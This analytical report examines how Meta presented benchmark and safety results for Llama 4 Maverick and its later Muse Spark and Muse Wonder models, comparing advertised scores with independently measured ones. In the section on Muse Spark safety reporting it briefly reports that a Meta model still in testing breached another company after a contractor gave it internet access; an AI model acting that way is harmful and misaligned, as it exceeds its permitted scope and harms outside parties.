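Meta reported that Muse Spark refused 98.0% of prompts on a test of hazardous biology, compared with 95.4% for Claude and 75.4% for GPT-5.4. Meta's figure is for the finished assistant with its extra protections, but it tested the rival models through their developer interfaces, which lack any additional protections in those companies' own apps. It disclosed both facts in separate notes, so a reader who looks only at the table could again credit one version of a product with an advantage that belongs to another.

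In the Muse Spark report, Meta published the scores but withheld details of its safeguards that attackers could exploit. Secrecy was therefore not a good reason to omit all the numbers for Llama 4 in 2025. The contrast does not prove that Meta tested the older models badly, since Muse Spark is much more capable, and a model that might help someone build a weapon requires more testing and explanation.

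Meta has also begun to report on versions separately. It promised further reports whenever a new version or use might carry different risks, and has since published the *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026), on a version released that June, and the *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report*.

Even with the new reporting, a Meta model still in testing breached another company after a contractor gave it internet access, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026). Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, told Axios that Meta had not yet had to pause any work for safety reasons but had "meaningfully increased" its investment in safety.

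The first Muse Spark report has two gaps that matter when comparing it with the Llama 4 card. Meta tested the assistant against its ordinary content rules, which cover child safety and violence, but chose not to publish the figures. It also did not test the effects of malicious retraining, because it assumed users would have no access to the weights. That assumption does not hold for Muse Spark Open, whose weights Meta published in October 2026.

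## Whether exposure changed Meta's conduct

Testers noticed the mismatch within about a day, LMArena ranked the released Maverick within a week, and some developers who had trusted Meta stopped doing so. This may discourage Meta from advertising the wrong model's score again, but it doesn't show that Meta won't, or that further rules would add little.

That conclusion depends partly on whether Meta suffered for a misleading score, which would give it a reason to be more careful with its claims, or for a weak model, which would give it a reason to build a better one. It also depends on how Meta has presented the models it has launched since.

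### What the affair cost Meta

LeCun gave the most direct testimony. He told the Financial Times that Zuckerberg "basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved in this" and "basically sidelined the entire GenAI organization", the group that had built Llama 4. The Decoder quotes these words straight after his remark about fudged results, so "this" seems to mean the benchmarks. Ngo (2026), in *AI godfather Yann LeCun calls Meta billionaire AI chief Alexandr Wang ‘inexperienced’*, gives two causes: disappointing progress on Llama had frustrated Zuckerberg, and he lost confidence in the people involved after the accusations of gaming.

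LeCun is not quoted saying whether Zuckerberg objected to the misleading score itself or to the embarrassment when outsiders found it. The difference matters because staff who see colleagues punished for embarrassing the company may only learn to hide things better. LeCun's account is also hard to reconcile with Zuckerberg's remark to Patel, three weeks after the launch, that he was "pretty happy" with the first Llama 4 models. Zuckerberg may have been hiding his anger, or he may have become angry later, when Behemoth was delayed.

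On 30 June 2025, less than three months after the launch, Zuckerberg announced a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, with Alexandr Wang as chief AI officer. Wang had run Scale AI, a data-labelling company in which Meta had just agreed to buy a 49% stake for $14.3 billion. Journalists often link this overhaul to the benchmarks. VentureBeat wrote that Llama 4's bumpy rollout "apparently spurred" it, and mentioned mixed reviews and "admissions of gaming benchmarks". "Admissions" is too strong for Meta as a company, which had denied manipulating its results. *Life After Llama*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, connects the reorganisation to a different charge, that Llama 4's training data contained benchmark answers.

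The weakness of the models explains most of the overhaul better than the score does. Bloomberg reported in June 2025 that Zuckerberg was unhappy with Llama 4, and the delay to Behemoth drew him into the daily running of Meta's AI work. Meta would not have spent $14.3 billion to fix a misleading sentence in an announcement. In April 2026 it measured the overhaul against the old model's abilities, claiming that its new methods could match Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the computing power. If Maverick had been the best open-weight model and Meta had advertised it with the same wrong score, Zuckerberg would have had little reason to replace the organisation that built it. The affair probably made things worse for the people involved, as LeCun says, but it seems unlikely to have been the main cause.

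The departures are even harder to trace to the leaderboard. LeCun said many people had left and more would. His own reasons for leaving were mostly about research, and he told the Financial Times that staying had become "politically difficult". Pineau's exit predated the launch, and Tian lost his job in later layoffs. Al-Dahle had also left by July, when Fortune (2026) attributed his denial about test sets to "a former Meta AI executive". The timing alone doesn't connect his departure to the score.

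There is no good evidence that anyone outside Meta penalized it over the benchmark claims. Neither The Decoder nor Ngo mentions action by a regulator, court or shareholder. But both were writing about LeCun's interview and had little reason to give a full account of legal action, so the omission is only weak evidence that there was none. The consequences people have described are lost trust and an internal upheaval that would probably have happened anyway.

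### The first Muse models

Meta launched Muse Spark, its first model after the overhaul, on 8 April 2026. The company had as much reason to impress as it did a year earlier. Kahn (2026), in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*, called the model a bellwether for Zuckerberg's multibillion-dollar AI push.

This time Meta admitted weaknesses in the announcement, naming long tasks and coding as areas with "current performance gaps". It also linked to a document explaining its tests. For SWE-Bench Verified, a coding benchmark, Meta stated which tools the model had, averaged 15 attempts at each problem, and named three problems whose faulty tests it had repaired. In 2025, Meta's explanation of the LMArena result was one line under a chart.

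However, one score in the Muse Spark announcement resembles the Maverick case, because it came from a version of the model that was not yet available to everyone. Meta advertised 58% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many disciplines, using Contemplating mode, which runs several copies of the model in parallel. Muse Spark was available that day, but Meta said it would introduce Contemplating mode gradually. According to *Life After Llama*, the testing company Artificial Analysis measured the ordinary Thinking mode at 39.9%, behind Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 44.7% and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at 41.6%.

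On launch day, many readers saw a score about 18 points higher than the one an outside tester got from the mode readers could use. But Meta named the higher-scoring mode beside the score, said it was coming, and did release it. Meta had also named the version of Maverick behind its earlier score, but did not release that version.

Meta was more careful still with Muse Spark 1.1, which it released on 9 July 2026 with an evaluation report of more than 100 pages. Meta said in the report that it had obtained all of the model's results through the Meta Model API, the programming interface it was opening to developers. This is the most direct remedy for the Maverick problem, because the model tested is then the one customers can pay for.

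Meta's rules for reporting rivals' scores were fairly generous. For coding and agent tests, it used the figures OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had published for their own models, and ran its own tests only where there were none. For most other tests, it used the higher of the rival's figure and its own measurement. It also warned that its setup might not get the best results from other companies' models. Several results came from outside organisations, though two of the coding and agent benchmarks came from Scale AI, of which Meta owns nearly half. Meta named Scale as the source but did not mention the stake in its notes on those tests.

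Meta was less forthcoming in its choice of comparison models. It compared Muse Spark 1.1 with Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Fortune noted that Meta did not say how the model compared with the latest releases from OpenAI and Anthropic, and that on one coding leaderboard the model ranked behind Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6. FastML made a similar complaint in 2025, when Meta left Gemini 2.5 off its Llama 4 launch chart.

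### A complaint about computing limits

Because Meta had described its methods in detail, readers could find fault with them within hours. GodelNumbering, a user of the forum Hacker News who claims to have worked at Meta, objected to the company's result on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test in which a model has to complete 89 tasks by typing commands into a computer. Meta wrote that it had capped resources at 6 processor cores and 8 gigabytes of memory.

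According to GodelNumbering, no task in the official test allows 6 cores, only 8 of the 89 allow that much memory, and exceeding the limits "disqualifies the results". The limits can affect whether a model succeeds. For example, one task is to train a small neural network on a single core with 2 gigabytes of memory, and most of the time is spent waiting for the training to finish. With more cores, a model that wrote slow code might still meet the deadline.

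Other users were less concerned. One said the limits were recommendations, and cited tests by Anthropic in which up to three times the resources made no significant difference to scores. GodelNumbering replied that those tests were on the previous version of the benchmark, and that the new version had fixed the problems behind the results. Neither side ran Muse Spark 1.1 under both sets of limits, so it is unknown whether the extra resources raised its score.

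Even if GodelNumbering is right, this is a much smaller fault than the one involving Maverick. Meta tested the model it was selling and published the setting that critics considered unfair.

### Muse Wonder

On 12 October 2026 Meta released two stronger models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) described both as delivering "state-of-the-art performance" on personal and professional tasks. Its table compares them with three rivals on 14 tests. PyTorchKR's *Meta, Muse Wonder 출시* (2026), a review from a Korean developers' community, counted seven tests where one of the Wonders came first and six where Claude Opus 5.5 did.

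Developers can use the ordinary Muse Wonder through Meta's API, but Full is available only in Muse Code, Meta's coding program, to people who pay at least $50 a month. PyTorchKR found that Full earned most of Meta's first places, and that the ordinary version beat all three rivals on only four of the 14 tests. A developer who read the table quickly and then bought API access would get the weaker model, even at the highest effort setting. This is the nearest Meta has come to repeating the Maverick mistake. But Meta gave the two models different names and separate scores, its documentation warns that the highest setting does not select Full, and anyone willing to pay can use Full.

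Meta's most impressive claim was a score of 57.5 for Full on SWE-Marathon, a test of long software projects. According to 虎嗅网's *花了几百亿美金，但扎克伯格的AI翻身仗栽在一盏灯上* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the launch, Meta's table listed Claude Opus 5.5 at 46.3 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 42.5. PyTorchKR found Full at 53.1 on the benchmark's official leaderboard, still first but only 1.8 points ahead of Claude Sonnet 5.5, which was not in Meta's table.

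The models in this test also ran in different agent software, which supplies a model's tools, keeps track of its progress and helps it recover from errors. Better software can raise the same model's score. Meta stated in its model card that GPT-6 Astra had used OpenAI's Codex and Claude Fable 5.1 had used Anthropic's Claude Code (郑, 2026, *Muse Wonder 建模大翻车，亚历山大·王辩护遭马斯克无情补刀*).

This choice is easier to defend than some of the commentary suggests. Customers mostly use these models in their makers' own programs, so the comparison gives them useful information about the products. Putting every model into one program would not be obviously fairer, because companies now train their models for particular software and a common program would suit some models better than others. Willison, in *Introducing Muse Code and Muse Spark 1.2*, quotes Meta as saying that it had trained that earlier model with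 Muse Code so that they would work best together. But the SWE-Marathon result cannot show how much of Full's lead comes from the model itself.

Meta's claim about memory is the hardest to check. On MemoryBench, Meta's internal test, the ordinary Muse Wonder scored 85.6, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 81.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored 81.4. The Stochastic Parrot's *Meta's Chart Has Muse Wonder 4.1 Points Ahead on Its Own Benchmark* (2026), an audit written by an AI model, noted that Meta's description of the test doesn't give the number of questions.

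Meta did not publish the number of questions, so readers cannot tell whether a lead of 4.1 points is more than luck. If each question is marked right or wrong, the standard error of the difference between the two scores would be about 5.2 points with 100 questions, and the lead could easily be luck. With 2,000 questions it would be about 1.2 points, and luck would be an unlikely explanation.

### The lava lamp and Wang's reply

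Shortly after the launch, the developer community BridgeMind asked Muse Wonder to program a three-dimensional lava lamp with a glass case, moving lava and realistic light. According to 郑, it produced a red cylinder. BridgeMind accused Meta of "benchmaxxing", which means tuning a model so heavily for benchmarks that its scores no longer reflect its general ability, and Elon Musk commented "Hmm".

Wang replied that his team had not explicitly trained the model on 3D demonstrations and perhaps should have, but he still encouraged developers to try it for coding. His answer was more candid than the one Meta's spokesperson gave in 2025, because he conceded the failure and offered a reason for it. The model card had already listed 3D tasks as a weakness.

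One lamp is very weak evidence of benchmaxxing. BridgeMind tested the ordinary Muse Wonder, while some of the scores that had attracted attention came from Full. A model can also fail at one kind of task even if its makers didn't aim at any benchmark. 郑 adds that code for a 3D scene may run without errors and still look completely wrong, so the automatic checks companies use to train coding models would miss the problem.

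The episode does expose a problem with Meta's presentation that the critics seem to have overlooked. In the same announcement, Meta demonstrated Muse Wonder's coding ability with "a playable 3D kitchen game" the model had built. A developer who saw the game would reasonably expect the model to manage a lamp, and would have to open the model card to learn that 3D work was a known weakness. Meta had also put a flattering example in Maverick's announcement and the qualification elsewhere.

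Meta also discussed benchmaxxing in the announcement. It separated tasks it had focused on in post-training from those it had not, and compared Full with its own earlier Muse Spark 1.3. Full did better on the second group than the earlier model's pattern would predict, which Meta attributed to a stronger base model. This is a sensible experiment, and few companies publish anything like it. But Meta chose both groups of tasks and left rival models out of the comparison, so the result cannot show whether Muse Wonder's scores overstate its ability more than Claude's do.

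### Whether this is the same fault

| Launch | Advertised result | Who could use the version that earned it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick, April 2025 | 1417 on LMArena | Nobody, apart from visitors to LMArena |
| Muse Spark, April 2026 | 58% on Humanity's Last Exam | Users of Contemplating mode, which Meta introduced gradually |
| Muse Spark 1.1, July 2026 | All of Meta's own test runs | Developers, through the API |
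| Muse Wonder Full, October 2026 | 57.5 on SWE-Marathon | Muse Code subscribers, but not API customers |

Meta does not seem to have repeated what it did in 2025, when it advertised a product with the score of a model it was withholding. It still chooses tests, settings and competing models that favor it, and gives its strongest version the most attention. Other AI companies do this too, and it misleads readers less than the 2025 advertising did, because readers who look can usually find out which version earned which score.

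It is harder to say whether exposure caused the improvement. Meta's AI work has new leaders, and Wang's team might have documented its tests properly even if nobody had noticed the Maverick switch. Meta also began selling access to its models through an API, and business customers expect to know what they are buying. LMArena's new rules also make one form of the old mistake harder to repeat. Exposure may have contributed to all of this, but nobody at Meta has publicly cited it as the reason.

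### Checking a model that only Meta can run

People discovered the mismatch quickly in 2025 because Meta had labelled the score and testers could compare the two versions of Maverick, one of which was a fixed public file.

Meta has not released the weights of Muse Wonder, and Muse Spark was also closed at launch. Outsiders can still test such models. Artificial Analysis measured Muse Spark, and TechRepublic's *Meta Says Muse Spark 1.3 Beats GPT-5.6 Sol at Coding* (2026) reported within days of that model's release that independent tests showed mixed benchmark results and higher costs per task than Meta's efficiency claims suggested. Most buyers want to know how well a model works, and open weights are not essential for testing that. Many of the people who noticed the Maverick mismatch had used hosting services rather than their own machines.

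Outsiders are less able to tell which model they are testing. If Muse Wonder scored several points lower in an independent test than in Meta's table, the cause could be a different version, a different setting, different agent software or a later change by Meta. For example, Meta's SWE-Marathon score for Full differs from the official one by 4.4 points. The difference may well have an innocent explanation, but outsiders cannot load a fixed copy of the model to look for it.

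They also depend on Meta's terms. Full runs only inside Muse Code, so testers cannot call it through the API alongside its rivals. The Stochastic Parrot could not test even the ordinary version, because its own settings block any service that might retain its data. Testers who can download a model's weights don't have this problem.

Another weakness of the argument from self-correction is that it relies on cases outsiders caught, and nobody can count the ones they missed. If Meta had offered Maverick only through its own service and left out the label, it could have blamed any difference in style on a setting, or replaced the model before anyone proved otherwise.

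### The outside auditors

An auditor with access to a company's records could fill part of this gap. On 3 December 2026 the White House said that Meta, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and to hire outside auditors by the end of the month, Reuters reported. The agreement implements voluntary commitments the companies made in September.

It is not yet clear whether these auditors will examine capability claims. The commitments concern safety and internal controls, and the minimum standards for those controls are not due until 31 January 2027. An auditor who looked only at safety could approve a company's procedures without reading its launch announcements.

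Safety results, like advertised benchmark scores, depend on which version the company tested. To check which version that was, an auditor would need the company's internal record of the version used for each test. The auditor could then use the same record to check the benchmark scores with little extra work. An auditor who had done this for Llama 4 would have found, before the announcement, that Maverick's leaderboard score came from an experimental version.
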